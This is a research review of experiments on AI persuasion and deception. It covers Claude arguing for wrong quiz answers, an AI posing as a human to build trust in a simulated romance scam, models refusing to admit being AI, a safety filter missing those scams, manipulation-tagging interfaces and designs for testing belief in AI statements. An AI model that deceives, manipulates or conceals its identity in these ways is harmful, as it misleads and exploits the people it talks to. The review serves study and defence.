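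Some people who followed Claude's incorrect suggestions would have answered wrong anyway, since people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Relative to that baseline, Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for human persuaders.

Averaged over arguments for right and wrong answers, accuracy was 68.8% with Claude, 70.2% with a human persuader and 70.2% alone. The persuaders helped about as much as they harmed, so people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a signal detection analysis that counts rejecting a wrong suggestion as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.06 with Claude and 1.09 with a human. It was also 1.06 for people who worked alone, when their answers are compared with suggestions they never saw. The criterion, which is higher when people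 accept suggestions more readily, rose from 0 alone to 0.23 with a human and 0.40 with Claude. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that Claude mainly made people more willing to accept its suggestions, right or wrong.

A d′ of about 1 is far above the 0.24 typical of lie detection, but the tasks differ. A quiz taker can check a suggestion against general knowledge, but an Avalon player cannot use it to check whether another player is a spy.

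The persuaders argued for right and wrong answers equally often, so by the updating rule, only the content of a persuader's argument could be evidence for an answer, not the recommendation itself. But quiz takers didn't know about this equal split. Liu and colleagues had told them that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", a much weaker warning than the rules of Werewolf give.

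#### The follow-up with DeepSeek

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. This experiment had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment on the trivia and illusion questions included in both experiments.

People followed incorrect suggestions 34.7% of the time when they came from DeepSeek and 28.2% when they came from humans (p = 0.013). They followed correct suggestions 91.9% and 89.8% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the questions, people were right 75.3% of the time on their own, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. A quiz taker who got right and wrong advice from DeepSeek equally often would have averaged 70.7%, less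 than people scored on their own.

The comparison with humans is weaker than in the first experiment because participants were not randomly assigned to face DeepSeek or a person. Still, both models misled people more often than paid humans did, and both are old by late-2026 standards.

#### Fading over ten questions

On the first quiz question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this gap narrowed by about one point per question. DeepSeek's lead over human persuaders started at about 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders' effectiveness stayed the same throughout the quiz.

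Compliance fell mostly for Claude's incorrect suggestions, by 1.6 points per question. The fall for correct suggestions was small and not statistically significant. This is encouraging, because growing suspicion alone would have made people reject both kinds of suggestion more often.

Liu and colleagues also looked at cases in which a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After such a case, overall compliance with Claude was 60.5%, versus 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, it hardly differed (59.1% and 60.0%). Perhaps people forgive a bad argument from a person more easily than a confident, polished one from an AI. But the analysis was exploratory, and the models' repetitive style may also have put people off.

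#### Conviction

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were persuasive partly because they expressed more conviction. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and fewer hedges than the human persuaders. It also wrote an average of 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for a human.

They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage, and hedging did not predict compliance. DeepSeek used maximizers even more than Claude but persuaded people less, so conviction is at most a small part of the explanation. Nobody varied conviction experimentally, and a much better test would be to have Claude make the same arguments in confident and cautious wording.

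### A week of texting with a stranger

In a romance-baiting scam, also known as pig butchering, a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish, translate or draft messages.

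The researchers then simulated the trust-building stage. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers thought both were people. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages. Other parts of the program split them into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, summarised earlier days and restarted the conversation after long silences. The human partners followed a similar plan with similar invented backgrounds. They were recruited from a university and had six hours of training, so experienced criminals might have done better than the people Prada (2026) calls human scammers in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*.

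On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers then filled in three standard questionnaires about trust and connection.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.007) |
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.004) |
| Feeling of connection | Higher for the AI (p = 0.020) |
| Reliability | No clear difference (p = 0.076) |
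| Installed the app | 46% for the AI, 18% for the person |

The compliance figures mean that about ten volunteers installed the app the AI recommended and about four installed the one the person recommended. Since every volunteer dealt with both, the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the AI's, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.03. If even one of them did not, the p-value would be at least 0.07. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle app, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

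The trust ratings are better evidence, though they don't show why people trusted the AI more. Volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". The human partners were doing this as part of their job and may have been less available or less interested. A person as attentive as the AI might have earned as much trust.

Trust in a partner also differs from belief in what the partner says. The agent's life story was entirely false, but nobody asked the volunteers whether they believed each part of it. The best evidence of belief is anecdotal. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, it blamed forgetfulness, and volunteers accepted this as readily as Diplomacy players accepted Cicero's excuses about missed messages. One volunteer suspected that the partner was an AI and asked about it, but was reassured by the explanation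 that it was typing between work projects.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had previously explained away. Another, simpler explanation is that the volunteers now had to choose between two partners, knowing that exactly one was an AI, which is much easier than wondering unprompted whether a friendly stranger is real. The conversations evidently contained enough clues, but people had no reason to look for them, as truth-default theory predicts.

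Asking the models directly wouldn't have helped much. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of "Are you an AI?" to three models instructed to pose as human, 20 times each, and none ever admitted it. Newer models may behave differently. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked.

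Automatic filters were no better. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of simulated tax scams but correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. Tax scams contain threats and demands, while the early weeks of romance baiting consist of ordinary friendly messages. A filter or a person checking those messages one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

### From games to ordinary settings

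People distrusted Cicero, but in the quiz and the texting experiment they followed or trusted the AI more than a human. Listeners in those two studies expected less deception and were less sure they were talking to an AI, and the models were at least two years newer than Cicero and far more coherent. Because all these things differed at once, the comparison can't show how much of Cicero's poor reception was due to the game.

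AISI has some evidence that newer agents do well even against people who are on guard. In a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Anna Gausen describes social deduction games in which about 16,000 people had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting secret information out of them. This suggests that Cicero's age mattered, and that a warning plus a reason to be careful may not protect people from a current model. However, the games measured whether people gave up a secret, not whether they believed particular statements.

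Poor detection is harder to compare because neither study measured how well people recognise an AI's lies when they have only its statements to judge by. Quiz takers resisted more than half of Claude's wrong suggestions, but they could rely on their own knowledge. People in the texting experiment never had to judge any statement. Diplomacy and RogueAI come closer to measuring this kind of detection.

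AISI's Human Influence team has also studied persuasion in general. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of experiments with more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. AI can also change what people do. In an experiment with 14,779 British adults, described in Faisal's *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (2026), a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%.

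The largest of these projects tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), a model's persuasiveness did not depend mainly on its size, and further training could make very small models as persuasive as the largest ones. A safety test limited to the largest models would therefore miss some of the most persuasive models.

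A model can persuade with true statements as well as false ones, so these results do not show that people believe false statements from AI. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. Simon also thinks people may be harder to influence in real life than in experiments, because they don't have to spend ten minutes talking to the persuader and can hear from the other side.

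In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 233 people making financial and emotional decisions with AI agents. Agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful choices, even when the researchers had not told the agents which tactics to use.

### Exposing manipulation during a conversation

If people miss deception because nothing prompts them to look for it, a warning during the conversation might help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents DISARM, a chat interface that points out an AI agent's manipulative tactics as the agent uses them.

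In the experiment, 488 participants each chose a topic they wanted advice on and rated how true a related statement was from 0 to 100. They then exchanged seven to ten messages with an agent that secretly tried to make them believe the statement more, and rated it again. For example, an agent might push high-risk decisions on somebody asking about money.

After the agent's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, manipulative replies carried a tag such as "emotional" or "social". Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might work on the reader, and the agent's hidden aim. The other 250 participants talked to the same agent without the notice, tags or explanations.

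Belief in the statement rose by 15.3 points without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase. Participants with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 versus 4.30 out of 7) and the agent as less ethical and less reliable.

The effect is large, but it doesn't show that DISARM made people better judges. Every agent in the experiment was manipulative, so a participant who stopped believing anything after the first notice would have done very well. Testing DISARM on an honest agent, with some false tags, would show whether people can still accept good advice. After reading that a chatbot was manipulating them, some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their mind. The experiment also tested all the features together, so the tags and explanations may have added little to the notice.

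The tags were also unusually accurate, because they came from the agent itself. Before each reply, the agent planned which tactic to use and which aim to pursue, and DISARM displayed this plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't provide. Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but a language model's labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. DISARM therefore shows what a nearly perfect detector, which nobody has built, might achieve.

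Even with the warnings, people rarely challenged the agent's motives. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 4.6% did so, while 28.4% disputed the content of the advice and 40.5% showed no resistance. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, but those who were easier to persuade may have had less reason to object.

### Advice from a lie detector

DISARM alerts people that an agent is manipulating them. A lie detector would instead assess whether a particular statement is likely to be a lie, and people would have to decide whether to accept that assessment. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied that decision in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*.

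In one experiment, 373 people each judged ten written accounts of real or partly invented experiences, such as a car accident or an operation. They saw a verdict beside each account, supposedly from an AI lie detector, and gave their own answer on the same scale, from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). The detector was fictitious, and the researchers, who knew which accounts were lies, generated verdicts that were right 89% of the time for half of the participants and 54% of the time for the rest.

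They measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for calling something a lie moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful because it doesn't depend on where a judge sets the threshold. It can be converted to d′ with the formula used for RogueAI, whose players had the equivalent of an AUC of 0.57.

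| Judge | AUC | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector alone | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| People advised by the accurate detector | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Weak detector alone | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| People advised by the weak detector | 0.57 | 0.25 |

People with the weak detector did about as well as people usually do without help. The accurate detector's advice therefore probably helped a lot, though the experiment had no group without advice to confirm this. People would have done much better still if they had copied its verdicts.

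People departed from the AI's advice mainly when it accused somebody of lying. On average, they moved those verdicts 19 points towards "true", but moved verdicts of "true" only 5 points towards "lie". The more confident the accusation, the further they moved it. This is partly because a verdict of −45 leaves more room for correction than one of −5. However, confident verdicts of "true" left just as much room, and people did not correct those more than less confident ones.

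Loconte and colleagues suggest that truth bias and the social consequences of calling someone a liar made people reluctant to accept accusations. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since people who thought they were better than the detector departed more from its judgments.

The accounts came from people, so the results may not apply to lies by an AI agent. Accusing a chatbot has few social consequences, which may be one reason DISARM's warnings had such a strong effect. In Diplomacy, people were also quick to suspect Cicero without any advice. A detector for Diplomacy would have to persuade people to drop their many false suspicions as well as accept its accusations. Loconte and colleagues' results suggest that people accept a verdict of "true" more easily than an accusation.

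## Designing a test of belief in an AI's statements

In the Diplomacy games, nobody knew which of Cicero's messages were lies, and RogueAI's players gave only one verdict per game. To find out which AI statements people believe and why, a study has to record whether each statement is true, how much the listener believes it, and how sensible it seems as a move in the game.

One way to test belief in an AI's statements is to show volunteers short scenes from a hidden-role game. Each volunteer sees what one player could have seen so far, reads a statement by another player and judges whether to believe it. Because the volunteers watch instead of playing, many of them can judge the same scene.

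### Labelling claims from the game log

In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game that suits this purpose. Six AI agents walk around a map of ten rooms. Five are Geese with tasks to finish, and the sixth is a Duck who secretly kills them. After somebody finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. The program logs every player's location throughout.

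To check what the agents say, a language model (GPT-5.5) splits each remark into separate claims, such as where a player was, whom the speaker saw or who the Duck might be. An ordinary program then compares each claim with the log and labels it true, false or unverifiable. Two more labels cover claims that are partly right, such as "I was there the whole time" from a player who was there only briefly. A human check of 200 claims found one error. In a separate check of 20 remarks, GPT-5.5 had picked out 220 of the 223 claims.

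Researchers shouldn't label claims true or false based on which side the speaker is on. In 270 games, 62.6% of the Duck's checkable claims were true, and 15.1% of the Geese's checkable claims about locations and sightings were false.

The labels depend on how the language model splits up the remarks. When Yuan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 for this step in 30 of the games, the share of the Duck's claims labelled false rose from 20.5% to 30.0%, although the log and checking program were the same. An experiment with a few hundred statements could avoid this problem by having people check every label.

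Promises need separate treatment, because "I'll vote for David" is neither true nor false until the vote. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) compares language models' public announcements with their later actions. It reports that six models broke their announcements 54% to 68% of the time in situations where doing so benefited the model and left the group no worse off. This comparison identifies broken commitments, which are not necessarily lies.

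### Varying truth and strategic sense separately

Players tend to lie when a lie would help them, so in ordinary play, whether a statement is true may be related to whether it makes strategic sense. Researchers who only sampled statements from real games would struggle to tell which of the two affected belief. They need true and false statements that make strategic sense, as well as true and false statements that don't.

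Suppose Carlos is the Duck and killed Beth in the security room early in the round. He later went from the medbay to storage, and nobody saw his route. David then found the body. The researchers prepare two versions of this scene that differ in Carlos's route but look identical to the listener.

| Carlos's statement | Strategic sense | Actual route | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I went straight to storage." | Sensible | Straight to storage | True |
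| "I went straight to storage." | Sensible | Through security | False |
| "I came through security just before David found the body." | Unwise | Through security | True |
| "I came through security just before David found the body." | Unwise | Straight to storage | False |

If the researchers typed these sentences into the scene, the true and false versions would be identical and listeners could only guess. The speaker therefore has to know the route and put the claim in their own words. The experiment then tests whether listeners can tell from the wording that a claim is false. It should also include scenes in which Carlos is a Goose, so that a false claim doesn't automatically mark him as the Duck.

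Listeners may not agree that the admission is unwise. In one QUACK game, a Duck said it had passed through security and seen Eve alive there, although she was already dead. It then asked why it would admit to being there if it had killed her. Experienced players who know Carlos's role should therefore rate beforehand how unwise each statement is. Researchers could also have AI agents continue the game many times from each statement and compare how often Carlos escapes ejection.

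These scenes test belief in claims the researchers chose, and an AI agent might choose better ones. A second stage should therefore use live games in which the agents decide what to say. The QUACK program would let a person take any player's place, but Yuan and colleagues left such games to future work.

### Telling lies from other false statements

The log can show that a statement is false, but not that it is a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why the second is so hard to establish for a language model. Their interest is in strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model can also say something false for other reasons:

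- **It is mistaken.** Geese in QUACK often misreported where they had been. The Duck probably makes similar errors, so some of its false claims may not be lies.
- **It has a trained habit.** A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so without trying to make Alice believe anything, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct.
- **It is role-playing.** When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with something to hide, it described its own posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction.
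- **The prompt has changed what it treats as true.** Gemini models that were told they were Qwen, a different company's model, were very hard to talk out of it.

A model's private reasoning can establish that it intended to deceive if it contains a plan to do so, but a model may deceive without writing a plan down. Another approach is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit rather than an intent to deceive.

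Researchers could do something similar by rerunning Carlos's scene after telling him that Ann saw him enter security. An agent that denied being there because it expected to be believed should now change its story, while one acting from habit might repeat the denial. They could also ask a separate copy of the agent, with no reason to deceive, which route it took. If the copy gives the wrong route too, the original statement was probably a mistake.

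Smith and colleagues also expect clearer evidence from agents that act as well as talk, because their actions can contradict their words. Agents in hidden-role games do both. An agent playing the Duck is still following instructions, though, so it may remain unclear whether it intends to deceive anyone. Researchers can still measure how often people believe its false statements, but they should be cautious about calling those statements lies.

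### Asking listeners what they believe

Before reading Carlos's statement, listeners estimate the probability that he went straight to storage. Afterwards they estimate it again and say how likely he is to be the Duck. They also rate how sensible the statement would be coming from a Duck and from a Goose. Both ratings matter because the updating rule compares the two roles.

Yang and colleagues showed each language model its earlier rating. They also considered asking for the two ratings independently, but a model might then reassess the whole game instead of responding to the new message. People would usually remember their first rating anyway, and the first question could make them pay unusual attention to Carlos's route. A randomly chosen half of the listeners should therefore give a rating only after the statement, to show whether the earlier question affects the later rating.

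The order of the later questions should also vary. People who have just said they believe Carlos may, to be consistent, also rate his statement as sensible. Another group should read an irrelevant remark by Carlos between the two estimates, because being asked twice may itself shift people's beliefs a little.

If people find sensible statements more believable whether or not they are true, they may be treating good strategy as a sign of honesty. But they may also have thought "I went straight to storage" was more likely than the alternative before the agent said it, and their earlier estimates would show this.

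### Paying for honest probabilities

Listeners have little reason to think hard about a probability unless accuracy pays. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. In one version, a listener reports a probability q that the claim is true and has this chance of winning a fixed prize:

- **if the claim is true:** 1 − (1 − q)²
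- **if the claim is false:** 1 − q²

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has an 80% chance of being true. Reporting 0.8 gives the listener a 96% chance of winning the prize if the claim is true and a 36% chance if it is false. The overall chance is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Reporting complete certainty would lower the overall chance to 80%. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* used this kind of rule to reward people for judging whether messages were truthful.

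Explaining the rule in detail can make people's reports less accurate. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told people the probability of an event and asked them to report it back. When people could see how each answer affected their chance of winning, 41.5% of reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% when they were told only that honest reporting gave them the best chance. The detailed figures also shifted wrong answers towards 50%. In the Carlos experiment, that shift would make listeners look less convinced than they were, so the short explanation is better.

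In live games, paying players to report their beliefs can also change how they play. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) describes a test-taker who is paid both for correct answers and for predicting whether each answer is correct. Someone unsure of the right answer might pick one they know is wrong, then earn money by confidently predicting that it is wrong. A player paid to predict whether the person they vote for is the Duck could do the same by voting for someone clearly innocent.

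Paying players for either the game or the prediction, chosen at random, would stop them from using one as insurance against the other, but they could still vote to make their predictions correct. Researchers can prevent this by asking about Carlos's past route, which no vote can change.

### Comparing AI and human speakers

Half of the statements should come from AI agents and half from people. In a random half of cases within each group, listeners should see a label identifying the writer as an AI or a person. Comparing unlabeled AI and human statements shows how differences in writing affect belief. Comparing the same AI statements with and without a label shows how knowing that an AI wrote them affects belief. The Diplomacy games could not separate these two effects.

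*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels outside games. It gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, each attributed to an AI, to a human expert or to nobody. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on attitudes or on how accurate people thought the messages were.

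*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found the same in conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one, although 97.8% of people who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its effect. Players in a hidden-role game already know that speakers may want to mislead them, so an AI label might add little. But a label could have a larger effect in a game than in the policy studies, because players may have their own ideas about how AI agents lie.

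All speakers should have the same facts. They should also have the same word limit, because AI agents often write much more than people do. Repeating the experiment without a limit would show whether length helps AI agents be believed. Listeners who saw no label should guess whether the speaker was an AI or a person only at the end, because asking earlier could make them suspicious.

### How many judgements the study needs

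RogueAI players were right 56.6% of the time. Suppose researchers want to be able to tell that accuracy from the 50% expected by guessing. They choose a 5% risk of a false alarm if people are only guessing, and an 80% chance (called power) of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of independent verdicts they need is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.566 × 0.434)) / (0.566 − 0.5)]² ≈ 450

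The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power.

Ten verdicts from one person are not independent, because some people are better judges than others. If verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers must multiply the total by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. That gives about 850 verdicts, or 85 people judging ten statements each.

Verdicts on the same statement can also be correlated. If all 85 people judged the same ten statements, and this correlation was also 0.1, the factor for statements would be 1 + 84 × 0.1 = 9.4. The 850 verdicts would give about as much information as 90 independent ones. The study therefore needs many different statements from many speakers as much as it needs enough listeners.

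Comparisons between groups take far more data. To detect whether an AI label changes accuracy from 50% to 56.6%, researchers would need about 900 independent verdicts in each group. If each person gives ten correlated verdicts, they would need about 3,400 verdicts in total, from 340 people. Detecting a label effect that is 6.6 points larger for AI speakers than for human speakers would take about 13,700 verdicts from nearly 1,400 people. A small study should therefore drop some comparisons.

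### What evaluators can infer from simpler measures

A company or regulator testing a persuasive AI may not be able to run the full experiment. Win rates are easier to collect, but they reflect everything an agent does. In QUACK, GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games as the Geese, the highest rate of three models, yet 16.4% of its checkable claims about locations and sightings were false. To test whether an agent's statements help it win, an evaluator can compare it with a copy that plays the same way but cannot speak. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) makes related comparisons, including games in which only the villagers or only the werewolves receive information about likely roles.

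Win rates are more useful for testing a lie detector. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose games between two equally skilled players, who should each win half the time. If one player gets a detector and wins more often as a result, the detector is probably providing useful information, and nobody has to label individual lies. But in Werewolf, the detector might only be recognising werewolves, who have the most reason to lie. Smith and colleagues suggest testing it on related games to rule this out. A detector that reads a model's internal activity should also do better than somebody who only reads the model's private notes.

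Votes are a closer measure of belief, but they can have several causes. After QUACK meetings in which the Duck told a checkable falsehood, the group ejected the Duck 75.2% of the time. Yuan and colleagues call this the lie detection rate, but some voters may have seen the Duck near the body and ignored what it said. The rate would be more informative if compared with the ejection rate after meetings in which the Duck said nothing false.

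Detection accuracy shows whether people can tell true statements from false ones, but not how many they believe. If half the statements are true, a listener who believes everything and a listener who doubts everything both score 50%. Evaluators should therefore report separately the shares of true and false statements that people believe. An AI judge can estimate these shares only if researchers have first checked its answers against people's answers.

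Belief shifts measure persuasion more directly, but a speaker can persuade people of true claims as well as false ones, so the average shift alone doesn't show whether listeners can tell them apart. For example, if belief rises by 20 points after true claims and by 18 after false ones, the speaker is persuasive and listeners can barely tell the difference.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured people's beliefs before and after conversations with Gemini 3 Pro, in experiments with 10,101 people. A comparison group read cards with similarly one-sided arguments. In the public policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. The two sets of instructions did not differ significantly in how much the model changed people's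 beliefs or behaviour. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to predict how persuasive a model will be.

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where people will use them. An AI that fails to fool anyone in a hidden-role game could still mislead people who ask it for financial advice.
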